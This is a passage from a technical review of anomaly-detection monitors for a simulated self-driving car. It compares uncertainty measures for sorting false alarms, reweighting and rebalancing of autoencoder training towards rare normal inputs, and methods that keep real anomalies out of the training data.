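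The bends on Mountain are gentle, and waypoints approximate the path better. Dropout failed to recover 14 false alarms there that cross-track error recovered, and 9 on Jungle. Stocco and Tonella explain the Jungle result by saying that the car can meet a hazard suddenly on a narrow road, and that dropout was slow to report the loss of confidence. But under their own rule, dropout fails to recover a false alarm only when it reports that the network is uncertain, so a delay in reporting uncertainty would have raised its recovery rate. A simpler explanation is that the network was uncertain on a few frames while the car stayed close to the centre.

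High recovery rates alone don't show that an uncertainty measure is useful, because a useless measure that always reported confidence would recover 100% of false alarms. If the fitted curve is accurate, the 95th-percentile threshold classifies about 95% of all sunny frames as confident, so dropout would recover about 95% of the alarms even if uncertainty were unrelated to the anomaly score. It actually recovered 92%, which suggests that the flagged frames were only slightly harder to drive than other frames. This supports the view that most alarms came from gaps in the monitor's training, but it doesn't show whether the network becomes uncertain before a crash. The 2020 study had only two failures, both in light rain, which is too few to settle that question.

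### How far to trust the network's own uncertainty

Michelmore and colleagues had already tested whether dropout variance identifies bad steering. On 200 images, they drew the predicted direction as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel, and marked the prediction safe if the line stayed on the road. A randomly chosen unsafe prediction had a higher variance than a randomly chosen safe one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

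Their other network chose among 200 steering classes, so they could calculate mutual information, a measure of how much the passes disagree beyond the uncertainty within each pass. This raised the figure to 77%. At the threshold they chose, it caught 81% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 28% of safe ones. These networks drove poorly, and the one predicting a continuous angle crashed about twice a lap, so the figures may not apply to a well-trained DAVE-2.

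*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports a larger test of DAVE-2 in the same simulator. It covered 265 failures in extreme weather, in milder weather, and in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks. The test compared dropout with deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starting points. For an ensemble, the variance between the networks' answers is the measure of uncertainty.

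| Method | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 88% | 36% | 46.9 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

The first two columns of figures are averages over the three kinds of failure and over warning times of one to three seconds, with each method at its best threshold. Increasing the number of passes from 32 to 128 did not help. Dropout scored 74 to 76, ensembles 90 to 94 and SelfOracle 75 on a combined measure that gives recall (the share of failures predicted) much more weight than precision. The difference between dropout and SelfOracle was not statistically significant.

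When dropout is used to sort alarms, its two kinds of error have different consequences. If its uncertainty is high while the car is coping, the builder leaves a false alarm out of the retraining data and loses a useful example. If its uncertainty is low just before a failure, the builder adds a true alarm to the retraining data as a normal case. In the milder weather, three seconds before a failure, dropout with 128 passes missed 37% of failures and the ensemble of five missed 30%. The milder weather matters most for sorting because the car sometimes copes with it and sometimes doesn't.

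The miss rates don't transfer exactly to Stocco and Tonella's sorting rule. Grewal and colleagues set the dropout threshold at the 99th percentile, higher than the 95th, which makes misses more likely. They also took the highest uncertainty in each one-second window, whereas the sorting rule uses single frames, some of which will have lower uncertainty than the window's maximum.

Other work mostly favours ensembles. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used uncertainty to weight prediction errors on recorded data, and the result had a correlation with actual driving scores of 0.69 with dropout and 0.80 with an ensemble. An exception is *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), where networks predicted the outcome of bumper tests. An ensemble of ten understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two, while dropout with learned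 rates gave reliable ranges. A builder should therefore test the chosen measure on failures of the actual main system before using it to sort alarms.

Any measure based on the main system's uncertainty can also miss hazards that the system doesn't detect, because a network that fails to register a pedestrian may still be confident about driving on. *AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses missed objects with a separate detection module and fixed rules that check each planned path for collisions, lane-keeping and progress. In simulated tests that included unusual situations, adding this system to existing driving networks nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, although in some cases the car avoided a collision but ended up stopped and unable to continue. The system controls the car and doesn't sort alarms, but the same checks could help sort them. They would cover only the hazards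 that the detectors and rules can recognise.

*Drive the Thoughts* uses a language model to judge whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. The lane-aware versions of this check flagged more unsafe trajectories than SelfOracle, but they also raised 18 to 38 false alarms on the 91 safe ones. The check can't catch an unsafe plan that is consistent with the model's reasoning.

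### What the checks cost at run time

At 13 frames a second, the car has about 77 milliseconds for each frame. The 128 dropout passes took 46.9 milliseconds on Grewal and colleagues' desktop processor. In 2020 Stocco and Tonella limited the car to 15 miles an hour because dropout harmed its driving at higher speeds. In 2021 they found that 128 passes no longer affected the driving, although larger numbers did. Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of five networks, running in parallel, was the fastest method they tested, although Stocco and Tonella had expected ensembles to be too slow for real-time use. The ensemble does need more training beforehand, because engineers have to train five steering networks.

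Some monitors avoid repeated predictions altogether. The one that Cheng and colleagues built adds only 2.49 milliseconds of processor time.

Cross-track error takes almost no computation, but the car must know its ideal path and its own position. The simulator provides both, while a real car has to estimate them with computer vision or dedicated sensors, and errors in those estimates would affect the sorting. Stocco and Tonella recommend cross-track error for lane-keeping wherever the car can measure it accurately.

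A builder could sort alarms for retraining after the drive, by saving the flagged frames and running the dropout passes overnight. Cross-track error is available afterwards only if the car recorded its position.

### Evidence from people, manoeuvres and written rules

A person can judge an alarm without relying on the main system. *Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Doshi and Yilmaz, 2020) presents a monitor that describes each object on camera by its motion, position and appearance, and measures how far this description is from stored normal examples. The monitor adds up the evidence over successive frames and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If a person marks the alarm as false, the monitor adds the descriptions from that stretch of video to its stored examples.

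The monitor was trained on ten minutes of footage from a street camera and then run on a feed more than eight hours long. After every 20,000 frames, a person roughly labelled the false alarms. The monitor learned from only 20% of them, but it then raised fewer false alarms than an identical monitor without updates. In a separate test, adding new examples took about ten seconds, while two methods based on neural networks needed hours of retraining.

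A person standing in the middle of the street caused one of the false alarms. That may be normal for a street camera, but it is a hazard for a car, so whoever labels the alarms has to know what the monitor is for. People can label alarms only after watching the recording, which becomes expensive when there are many alarms. Their labels are most useful for checking a sample of the automatic decisions, especially cases where the main system was confident.

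Sadhu, Misu and Pompili (2019), in *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection*, used the type of manoeuvre as evidence. Their data were 150 hours of steering, speed and pedal readings from real driving, with hand-made labels for manoeuvres. One network both rebuilt each five-second stretch of readings and predicted the manoeuvres in the next three seconds. They then divided the anomaly score $a$ by the rarity of the predicted manoeuvres $s_i$:

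$$a_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{a}{-\sum_i \log p(s_i)}$$

U-turns made up 0.23% of the data and ordinary driving along the road 87.15%. If $p$ is each manoeuvre's share of the data, the divisor is about 6.07 per step for a U-turn and 0.14 for ordinary driving. A U-turn would then need an original score about 44 times as high as ordinary driving to get the same scaled score. This removes false alarms on normal U-turns, but it could also hide a dangerous one, because the discount depends on the kind of manoeuvre, not on how well the driver carries it out.

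Sadhu and colleagues watched the video for the 23 highest-scoring stretches from each method. With an ordinary autoencoder, six showed normal driving and one showed a U-turn. With the scaled score, three showed normal driving and none showed a U-turn. This is an improvement, but it rests on a handful of cases. The scaling can be applied as soon as an alarm occurs if someone has labelled the manoeuvres beforehand. It doesn't help with rare inputs that have no label, such as an unusual shadow across the road.

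Written rules can mark rare behaviour as permitted before the monitor is used. Gaikwad, van der Aalst and Park (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Process Anomaly Detection*, did this for business records, where each case is a sequence of activities. Under one of their rules, "Final Decision" must eventually follow "Develop Method". Software extracts candidate rules from the records, and a person selects among those that seldom apply but almost always hold when they do.

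This method uses the rules to train the monitor and has no separate step for sorting alarms. The researchers first trained an autoencoder without the rare permitted sequences, then trained it further on them, rewarding both accurate reconstruction and output that satisfied the chosen rule. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved on seven of eight artificial datasets and two of three real ones, sometimes with only ten rare examples. On one artificial dataset, it rose from 0.38 to 0.58. The gain depended heavily on which rule they chose.

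However, Gaikwad and colleagues report that the gain on the artificial records came from catching more true anomalies, while precision fell very slightly. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that rules reduce false alarms on rare cases, which was the original aim. Such rules also suit records with named steps better than camera images, because a rule about a sunny bend would work only if the system could reliably recognise the bend.

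## Reweighting the training data towards rare inputs

After picking out the likely false alarms, the builder retrains the monitor to reconstruct those frames better. Adding them to the training set once has little effect, because a couple of dozen frames among thousands barely change the average loss. Stocco and Tonella tried two ways of giving such frames more influence. Rebalancing changes how often each frame appears in the training set. Weighted retraining keeps every frame and changes how much its error counts in the loss.

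### Dropping and copying frames

Rebalancing has four steps:

1. Divide the frames from a drive into likely false alarms and frames that the monitor reconstructed well.
2. Keep only one in every $d$ of the well-reconstructed frames.
3. Include each likely false alarm $o$ times.
4. Retrain the monitor on the new set.

Stocco and Tonella give an example with 2,314 well-reconstructed frames and 26 likely false alarms. Setting both $d$ and $o$ to 2 halves the well-reconstructed frames to 1,157 and doubles the likely false alarms to 52, for a total of 1,209 frames. The share of likely false alarms rises from 1.1% to 4.3%, and each one now counts $d \times o = 4$ times as much as before, relative to a well-reconstructed frame.

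In their 2021 experiments they kept about 3 frames a second out of 13 to 18 and doubled the false alarms, which works out at a factor of roughly 9 to 12. (The article says that they thinned the minority class, but the procedure thins the majority.)

Stocco and Tonella object to rebalancing mainly because the copies enlarge the training set when there are many false alarms. With both settings at 2, however, the set grows only if more than a third of all frames are false alarms. Dropping frames looks like the more serious problem, because a kind of scene with ten frames, all just below the threshold, would be left with about five and might start causing false alarms.

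### Multiplying each frame's error by a weight

Weighted retraining minimises

$$L_w = \sum_{i} w_i\, L\big(x_i,\, g(f(x_i))\big)$$

where $L$ is the usual loss for frame $x_i$ and its reconstruction, and $w_i$ is the frame's weight. Stocco and Tonella take the weight from the frame's reconstruction error under the existing monitor, so a frame with an error of 600 counts twelve times as much as one with an error of 50. They then continue training for 50 passes through the data, half as many as in the original training. The weights play no part once the monitor is back in use. Every weight must be positive, since a weight of zero discards the frame and a negative weight rewards poor reconstruction.

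The article leaves open two points that anyone rebuilding the method would have to decide. It says that the main system's confidence guides the weights, but the weights it describes depend only on the reconstruction error. It also says that the method adds no images, although the framework around it adds false-alarm frames to the training set.

The idea comes from Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, who searched for objects with high scores, such as promising drug molecules. They retrained a variational autoencoder or similar model on data weighted towards the best objects found so far, so that more of the latent space represented objects like those. They gave low-scoring data less weight rather than discarding it because neural networks need many examples to avoid overfitting.

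Tripp and colleagues based their weights on ranks. Adapted to a monitor, their formula is

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{kN + r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $r_i$ is the number of frames with a higher error than frame $i$, and $k$ controls how uneven the weights are. A very large $k$ gives nearly equal weights. The share of the total weight that goes to the worst-reconstructed fraction $q$ of the frames is approximately

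$$\frac{\ln(1+q/k)}{\ln(1+1/k)}$$

This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For the worst 2% of frames, it is 7.6% with $k = 0.1$ and 24% with $k = 0.01$.

Stocco and Tonella base their weights on the error itself. Tripp and colleagues explain that weights based on raw values are sensitive to outliers, and because the weights share a fixed total, one extreme value reduces the influence of every other example. In a monitor's training data, the frame with the highest error may well be a real anomaly. Weighting by rank limits the damage, since that frame gets the same weight however large its error is. *TailedCore* (2025) addresses training sets in which some kinds of product have very few images and some images show defects.

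Large weights also make training erratic, because a network learns from small batches of frames and one heavily weighted frame can dominate a batch. Tripp and colleagues copied any frame whose weight exceeded a cap, usually 5, and divided its weight among the copies, so that copying didn't increase the frame's total influence. A frame with a weight of 12 would become three copies with a weight of 4 each.

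Similar methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern classifiers, which learn from labelled data. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a paper on diagnosing faults in optical networks, trains a classifier, doubles the weight of every training example the classifier got wrong, and retrains it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) finds the rare examples automatically before retraining. It uses Waterbirds as a test, a set of bird photographs in which most birds appear against their usual background, land or water, and a few do not. Retraining with more emphasis on the detected examples raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the common groups fell by one or two percentage points.

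The detection step in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flagged about twice as many examples as there were rare ones, but most of the gain from reweighting remained. The paper's explanation is that giving extra weight to a common example does little harm. This is encouraging for monitors, whose alarms are also sorted imperfectly, but it comes from one dataset and one training run. With a monitor, some of the wrongly selected frames could also be anomalies, which was not a risk for the bird classifier.

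### How much weight is enough

The example with two axes shows why the size of the weight matters. There, the autoencoder kept only axis 1, which suited the common inputs but not the rare ones. If each rare input now has weight $w$ and each common input has weight 1, the weighted variances are

$$\text{axis 1: } 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02w \times 0.1 = 0.98 + 0.002w$$

$$\text{axis 2: } 0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02w \times 9 = 0.098 + 0.18w$$

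The autoencoder switches to axis 2 when the second figure exceeds the first, which happens at

$$w = \frac{0.882}{0.178} \approx 4.96$$

The factor of 4 from the rebalancing example would therefore change nothing here. Doubling the weight, as in *From Data to Decision*, would have an effect only after the third doubling.

When the weight on rare inputs exceeds 4.96, the only latent dimension represents the rare inputs instead of the common ones. The last two columns below assume Gaussian distributions and keep the original threshold of about 0.45, which allowed 5% false alarms overall.

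| Weight on rare inputs | Axis kept | Mean error, common | Mean error, rare | Common inputs flagged | Rare inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.96 | Axis 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.4% | 82% |
| Above 4.96 | Axis 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 3.4% |

The overall false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 49%. Weighting inputs by their group's mean error, 0.1 for common inputs and 9 for rare ones, would give each rare input 90 times the weight of a common one. That is far more than the switch requires, and it would raise the common inputs' error from 0.1 to 1. Weighting each input by its own error would favor the rare inputs even more, because the worst-reconstructed ones would get the largest weights.

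Repeating the procedure would not correct the overshoot. After the switch, the common inputs have the larger error, so the next round would give them ten times the weight of the rare ones and the autoencoder would return to axis 1, then switch back to axis 2 in the round after that. A builder who wants to update the weights repeatedly needs to limit them or change them gradually.

Changing the weight also can't produce a compromise in this example. A line at about 72 degrees to axis 1 would give both groups a mean error of 0.92, but the weighted loss is lowest when the line lies along one of the axes. The only exception is at the switching point, where every angle gives the same loss. A nonlinear network with more latent dimensions can adjust more gradually, so a real monitor probably wouldn't switch all at once.

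A second latent dimension removes the conflict, but if each input has only two numbers, it also makes the monitor useless. Suppose each input has a third number, with a variance of 0.01 in normal data for both groups. An autoencoder with two latent dimensions would keep axes 1 and 2. Both groups would then have a mean error of 0.01, and an input at 3 on the third axis would score 9. The monitor would still miss an input at 50 on axis 1.

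Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, proved a more general version of this for linear compression of two groups. They measured how much each group loses under a shared compression compared with its own best compression, and looked for the shared compression that minimizes the larger loss. With one extra dimension, an efficient algorithm can always match the smallest value of that loss possible with the original number of dimensions.

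Samadi and colleagues also found that principal component analysis reconstructed women's faces less accurately than men's in the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, even when they sampled the two groups equally. Weights that correct only for a group's size can therefore leave a gap in reconstruction error when one group's inputs are harder to compress.

### What retraining did to the false alarms

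Stocco and Tonella ran the first test of retraining, a small one, in 2020. They retrained a monitor for the Lake track with extra copies of its likely false alarms. In new drives, false alarms in sunshine fell from 65 to 1, and likely false alarms in light rain fell from 143 to 13.

In 2021, Stocco and Tonella retrained each of their eight autoencoders by both methods and drove the three tracks in sunshine again. These are the average counts per track, with dropout uncertainty or cross-track error as the evidence that an alarm was false:

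| Latent dimension and loss | Before | Rebalanced, dropout | Weighted, dropout | Rebalanced, cross-track | Weighted, cross-track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, squared error | 156 | 82 | 63 | 67 | 60 |
| 2, variational | 143 | 110 | 72 | 67 | 58 |
| 4, squared error | 152 | 40 | 27 | 42 | 25 |
| 4, variational | 129 | 47 | 29 | 28 | 21 |
| 8, squared error | 162 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 8, variational | 155 | 25 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
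| 16, squared error | 154 | 21 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 16, variational | 149 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 3 |

Weighted retraining left fewer false alarms than rebalancing in every row. The difference was statistically significant but small, whereas the difference between the original monitor and the weighted one was large.

The latent dimension mattered more than the choice of method. With dropout as the evidence, weighting removed about 60% of false alarms at dimension 2 with squared error, and about 93% at dimension 16 with the variational loss. As the two-axis example suggests, a short code can't represent both rare and common scenes well, so giving more weight to one makes the other worse, while a longer code can represent both.

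One result at dimension 2 looks like the overshoot in that example. On Mountain, with the variational loss and dropout, false alarms rose from 91 to 114 with rebalancing and fell only to 88 with weighting. Ordinary variation between drives could also explain a change of this size.

Before retraining, the false alarm rate was about the same for every code length (first column), because each monitor had its own threshold, set to allow about 5% false alarms. A longer code reduced false alarms only when retraining lowered the errors and the threshold stayed fixed.

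It is less clear which loss is better, and the article's conclusions conflict. In its summary of the comparison, squared error is superior, but in its discussion, the best configuration is the variational loss with 16 latent dimensions and dropout. With dropout and weighting, squared error left fewer false alarms at 2 and 4 latent dimensions, and the variational loss left fewer at 8 and 16. The differences are small enough that either loss is a reasonable choice.

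All the counts after retraining use the old threshold, although the framework calls for a new one after each update. If the builder reset the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, about one sunny frame in twenty would exceed it again. The table therefore shows how far the errors fell, but doesn't predict the alarm rate under a new threshold. Lower errors on normal frames could still help by allowing a lower threshold, provided the errors on dangerous frames haven't fallen as well.

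The experiment also had no control group of monitors retrained for another 50 passes without rebalancing or weights. Networks tend to learn rare inputs last, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. All the results come from one simulator, and the second drive passed the same bends as the first. The results show that retraining can remove known false alarms, but give little evidence about rare scenes that are new to the monitor.

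### What a reweighted model represents

A weighted model fits a different distribution from the one that produced the data. If inputs occur with density $p(x)$ and have weights $w(x)$, minimising the weighted loss is the same as minimising the ordinary loss on data with density

$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\int w(u)\,p(u)\,du}$$

*Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) states that under maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a density model, weighted estimates are the best fit to the reweighted distribution and generally differ from the ordinary estimates. In the two-axis example, weights of 0.1 for common inputs and 9 for the rare kind make the rare kind about 65% of the effective training data, although it is still only 2% of the inputs the monitor will receive.

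The same applies when the weights come from a model's mistakes. *Extrapolating Jet Radiation with Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) trains a model to generate simulated particle collisions. A second network estimates how much more often each kind of collision occurs in the real data than in the model's output, and the paper uses that ratio as a weight. According to the paper, this in effect changes the training distribution from $p(x)$ to $w(x)p(x)$, so collisions the model had under-produced are over-represented in training.

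In a density model of the earlier mixture, giving the rare kind a weight of $w$ reduces the gap in anomaly score between equally typical rare and common inputs from $\ln 49$ to $\ln(49/w)$, so a weight of 49 removes it. In the two-dimensional version, with a threshold that flags 5% of all inputs, a weight of 49 would reduce the share of rare inputs flagged from 100% to 5% and raise the share of common inputs flagged from 3.1% to 5%. The total number of false alarms would stay the same.

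The reweighted density is useful when the monitor is meant to recognise everything that the main system can handle. This is mostly true of a car's monitor, since a bend that the car takes safely is safe whether it comes up once a lap or once a month. The builder wants coverage, meaning low scores for every kind of nominal input, and matching the true frequencies makes that harder.

Other users want rare things flagged because they are rare. *J-PLUS* (2026) uses an autoencoder to search a sky survey for stars with unusual patterns of brightness across wavelengths. It keeps the latent dimension small so that the network captures the dominant patterns, because a larger network might also learn the minority populations and stop flagging them. A quality check removed about 8% of the initial sample, mostly binary stars, which made the remaining binaries more likely to show up as anomalies. Removing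 stars is equivalent to giving them zero weight in training, whereas a driving monitor needs rare normal inputs to have more weight.

A shift in how often an input occurs can also be a sign that conditions have changed. If patches of fog rose from 2% of frames to 40%, a monitor that had learned to give fog a low anomaly score would raise no alarm, because each frame would look normal on its own. A builder who reweights the training data therefore needs a separate way to track how often each kind of input occurs.

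The true frequencies matter for setting the threshold, too. Suppose a reweighted monitor flags 1% of common inputs and 9% of rare ones. Its false-alarm rate is 5% on training data weighted so that common and rare inputs each count for half. On the road, where only 2% of inputs are rare, the rate is $0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 9\% \approx 1.2\%$. A builder who chose the threshold to get a 5% rate on the weighted data would therefore have a monitor less sensitive to danger than intended. The builder should set the threshold on unweighted data and, where labels exist, check the rate for common and rare inputs separately.

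Training can concentrate on badly fitted data and still recover the original density. *Boosted Generative Models* (2017) trains a sequence of models, each on data reweighted towards what the earlier ones fitted badly, and multiplies them together. If the first model is $q_0(x)$ and a second fits the ratio $p(x)/q_0(x)$ perfectly, their product is $p(x)$. This gives a better density estimate but restores the higher scores for rare inputs, so it suits users who want scores to reflect how common an input is.

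### Penalties, longer codes and new examples

Instead of weighting examples, a builder can add a penalty to the loss when the monitor treats groups unequally. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, combined three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{parity}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{ranking}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The parity term is the size of the correlation between anomaly scores and group membership. The ranking term rewards the detector for ranking the members of each group in the same order as an ordinary autoencoder does. Without it, a detector could achieve equal flag rates by flagging members of each group at random.

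Shekhar and colleagues tested the detector on six datasets, including income and credit records, where one group was four times the size of the other. On their measure of how equal the flag rates were, the detector scored nine times as high as the plain autoencoder and five times as high as the best competing method. One of the competing methods gave the smaller group larger weights. A penalty can do better than weights because it acts directly on the scores, while weights affect only what the network learns, and hard-to-compress groups may need more than a fair share of the data.

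With two groups, the correlation is zero when their average scores are equal. In the two-axis example, this happens when the line is at 72 degrees, the compromise that weighting could not reach. Both groups would then have an error of 0.92 and equal false-alarm rates. But a penalty can only redistribute the errors that a short code causes, because it can't lengthen the code. The threshold for 5% false alarms would rise from 0.45 to about 3.5, so the monitor would miss anomalies that it used to catch.

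A builder without group labels for the training frames could use "likely false alarm" as the label, but that would put unusual shadows, sharp bends and bridges into one group. Ding and colleagues found that when one group was made up of many small subgroups, FairOD kept flag rates fairly even between the groups but raised more false alarms on the fragmented one. Rare road scenes are likely to be fragmented in the same way.

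A newer detector has a similar option. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes DEAN-Fair, a version of an ensemble detector, with a penalty based on the two groups' losses:

$$L_{\text{fair}} = \frac{|L_1 - L_0|}{|L_1| + |L_0|}$$

This is 0 when the losses are equal and approaches 1 when one is far larger. Another version leaves the individual models unchanged and gives some of them more weight in the combined score, which would let a builder adjust a monitor without retraining the models. The paper presents both as a toy example on criminal records, with people under 25 as one group, so they are untested for driving.

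A larger latent dimension needs no labels or weights, and the 2021 results suggest trying it before increasing the weights. The drawback is again that the autoencoder may reconstruct anomalies too. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns especially about training that reduces the error on normal data without limiting what else the network can reconstruct. Reweighting does this for rare inputs, so the warning applies to both remedies. The paper suggests searching for clearly abnormal inputs that still get a low score, which a builder could do before choosing a larger latent dimension.

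Neither weights nor a longer code supply new information about rare scenes. A common measure of what weighting costs is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of similar precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For a drive of 2,340 frames in which 47 are rare, a weight of 5 on the rare frames gives an effective sample size of about 1,840. A weight of 90 reduces it to about 110. The network would learn mostly from the 47 rare frames, and if those came from a single bend, they would be nearly identical. It could memorise the bend as it looked on that lap and still raise a false alarm there when the shadows moved.

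Collecting more rare examples avoids this, but takes more driving or simulation time. Cheng and colleagues save some of that time by searching near their monitor's errors and avoiding regions they have already sampled well. With the same amount of simulation, their search raised the monitor's F1 score by up to 13.2 points on dangerous situations it had previously missed, compared with sampling at random or searching only for collisions. Their monitor learns from labelled collisions, so the gain may not carry over to an autoencoder, but the search could still work for one if it looked near likely false alarms. For the sunny bend, the builder could simulate it at several times of day and from slightly different positions in the lane, then give the new frames a moderate weight.

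## Keeping real anomalies out of the reweighted data

Reweighting gives more influence to frames that the monitor reconstructs badly, on the assumption that they are rare but normal. An anomaly in the training data also has a high error, but it should count for less, or not at all. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) describes the same conflict for classifiers. Low-loss examples are safer to favour when some labels are wrong, because they are more likely to be clean, but high-loss examples are better to favour when some classes are rare, because they are more likely to belong to those classes. A monitor's builder may have both problems at once and cannot tell from a frame's error which one caused it.

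Contamination does harm because training lowers the error on everything in the data, including the anomalies. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that contamination hurt every score-based or reconstruction-based detector in its benchmark. Methods built for contaminated data therefore usually delete badly fitted examples or reduce their weight, which is the opposite of reweighting towards rare inputs.

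### Rejecting poorly fitted examples

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, trained an ordinary autoencoder on handwritten digits, of which 95% were zeros (the normal class) and 5% were twos (the anomalies). The error on zeros fell quickly at first. After a few hundred passes through the data, the error on twos was falling faster, because the largest remaining errors dominated the updates. By the time training converged, after more than 4,000 passes, the network reconstructed both digits about equally well. Longer training can help an autoencoder learn rare normal inputs, but for the same reason it also helps it learn anomalies.

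Their remedy used an adversarial autoencoder, which has an extra network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, here a two-dimensional bell curve, while the encoder learns to make its codes indistinguishable from those draws. Codes for common images then gather near the centre, and unusual images tend to end up further out. Training had three phases:

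1. Train on all images with equal weights for 500 passes.
2. Draw a boundary around the codes that leaves roughly 2% of images outside, give those images a weight of zero, and train for 100 more passes. Do this ten times.
3. Give negative weights to the rejected images with the highest errors (the top fifth), so that further training makes their reconstructions worse. The other rejected images keep a weight of zero.

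The weighted loss is the same formula that Stocco and Tonella later used, but they ruled out both zero and negative weights. With anomalies making up 1% of the training data, the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed, was as follows:

| Method | Zeros vs twos | T-shirts vs boots | T-shirts vs pullovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
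| Adversarial, no rejection | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, with rejection | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Rejection helped most with pullovers, which look most like the normal class. It added only 0.01 to 0.03 for kinds of anomaly absent from training.

Beggel and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase rejected many normal images. If each round removes 2% of the remaining images, ten rounds remove about 18%. In their cleanest test, which had some 6,000 training digits, roughly 1,100 images would be rejected and about 220 would get negative weights. Only about 6 of the training digits were anomalies, so nearly all the images in both groups would be normal.

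The error threshold in the third phase is meant to protect normal images that the second phase rejected by mistake. These images resemble the ones still in training, so the network should continue to reconstruct them well. This argument fails for a rare normal image, because it resembles few others. Removing it from training keeps its error high, so it gets a negative weight, which raises the error further. A monitor trained this way could end up giving the rare sunny bend a higher score than before. Balanced accuracy would barely change, because it averages over all normal images.

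Newer cleaning methods have a similar weakness. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) track how each example's reconstruction changes over the first ten rounds of training and delete examples whose changes are unusually erratic. In their tests, this removed up to 100% of the contamination and kept at least 90% of the normal data. However, the method also deletes examples from clean data. Masakuna and colleagues accept that rare edge cases may carry useful information, but they deliberately treat them as noise. If the method deletes 10% of the normal data, that could include every example of a kind of scene that makes up 2% of the data.

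Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, fine-tune a detector on the half of the images with the lowest anomaly scores, then gradually admit more. Their final cut-off is one median absolute deviation above the median, which would exclude a quarter of the images if the scores were spread symmetrically. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (50% is chance). With defects in 40% of the training images, their method raised one detector's AUROC from 87.4% to 99.2%. On clean data, it lowered the AUROC from 99.6% to 99.4%, which they say is probably because it excluded some informative normal images. The average loss is small, but it could be concentrated in a few rare kinds of image.

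### Product types with few images

Factory inspection allows a more controlled test of rarity than driving does. Researchers know which product each image shows, so they can make a product rare by deleting images of it. Ho, Peng and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Long-Tailed Anomaly Detection with Learnable Class Names*, built a benchmark this way from three image collections, MVTec, VisA and DAGM. "Long-tailed" means that a few classes have many examples and the others have few. They removed images only from the training sets.

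The imbalance factor is the number of images of the most common product divided by the number for the rarest, and ranged from 50 to 500. In the "step" version, half the products are common and half are rare, while in the "exponential" version the number of images falls gradually from one product to the next. MVTec's largest class has 391 training images, so a factor of 100 leaves about four images for the rarest products.

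On the step version of MVTec with a factor of 100, the existing detector UniAD had an AUROC of 99.6% on common products and 67.8% on rare ones. Ho and colleagues designed a detector that reconstructs image features and also uses a pretrained model linking images to text. Product names such as "PCB1" are of little use with such a model, so the detector learns an artificial name for each product. It uses the name to generate extra training features and to measure whether an image is closer to "a" or "a broken" example of the product.

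The reconstruction part alone, trained with these extra features, raised the figure to 76.5% for rare products and reached 99.1% for common ones. The complete detector gave the best result in 29 of 32 comparisons. Using artificial features more often for products with fewer images did not help and gave 75.8% for rare products.

This detector requires a label for the product in each training image. Yang, Peng and Yeh (2025) removed that requirement in *Toward Long-Tailed Online Anomaly Detection through Class-Agnostic Concepts*, and their method still scored 4.63 AUROC points higher on MVTec than methods that had the labels.

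The benchmark is less informative about false alarms. It calculates AUROC separately for each product and then averages the results. If every image of a rare product, normal or defective, scored 100 points higher, that product's AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor with one threshold for all products would flag many more of the product's normal images. The training sets also contain no defects, so the benchmark tests rarity without contamination.

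### How TailedCore separates rare products from defects

*TailedCore* tackles rarity and contamination together. It builds on detectors that cut each training image into patches, describe each patch with a pretrained network, and store a selection of these descriptions in a memory. These detectors score a new patch by the distance between its description and the nearest stored one.

The selection rule determines which problem such a detector handles well. PatchCore stores patches that differ from one another as much as possible, so it keeps rare products but also keeps defects. SoftPatch first discards the 15% of patches that stand out most from their neighbours, which removes defects along with most patches of rare products. TailedCore avoids this choice by identifying rare products from whole images and defects from patches:

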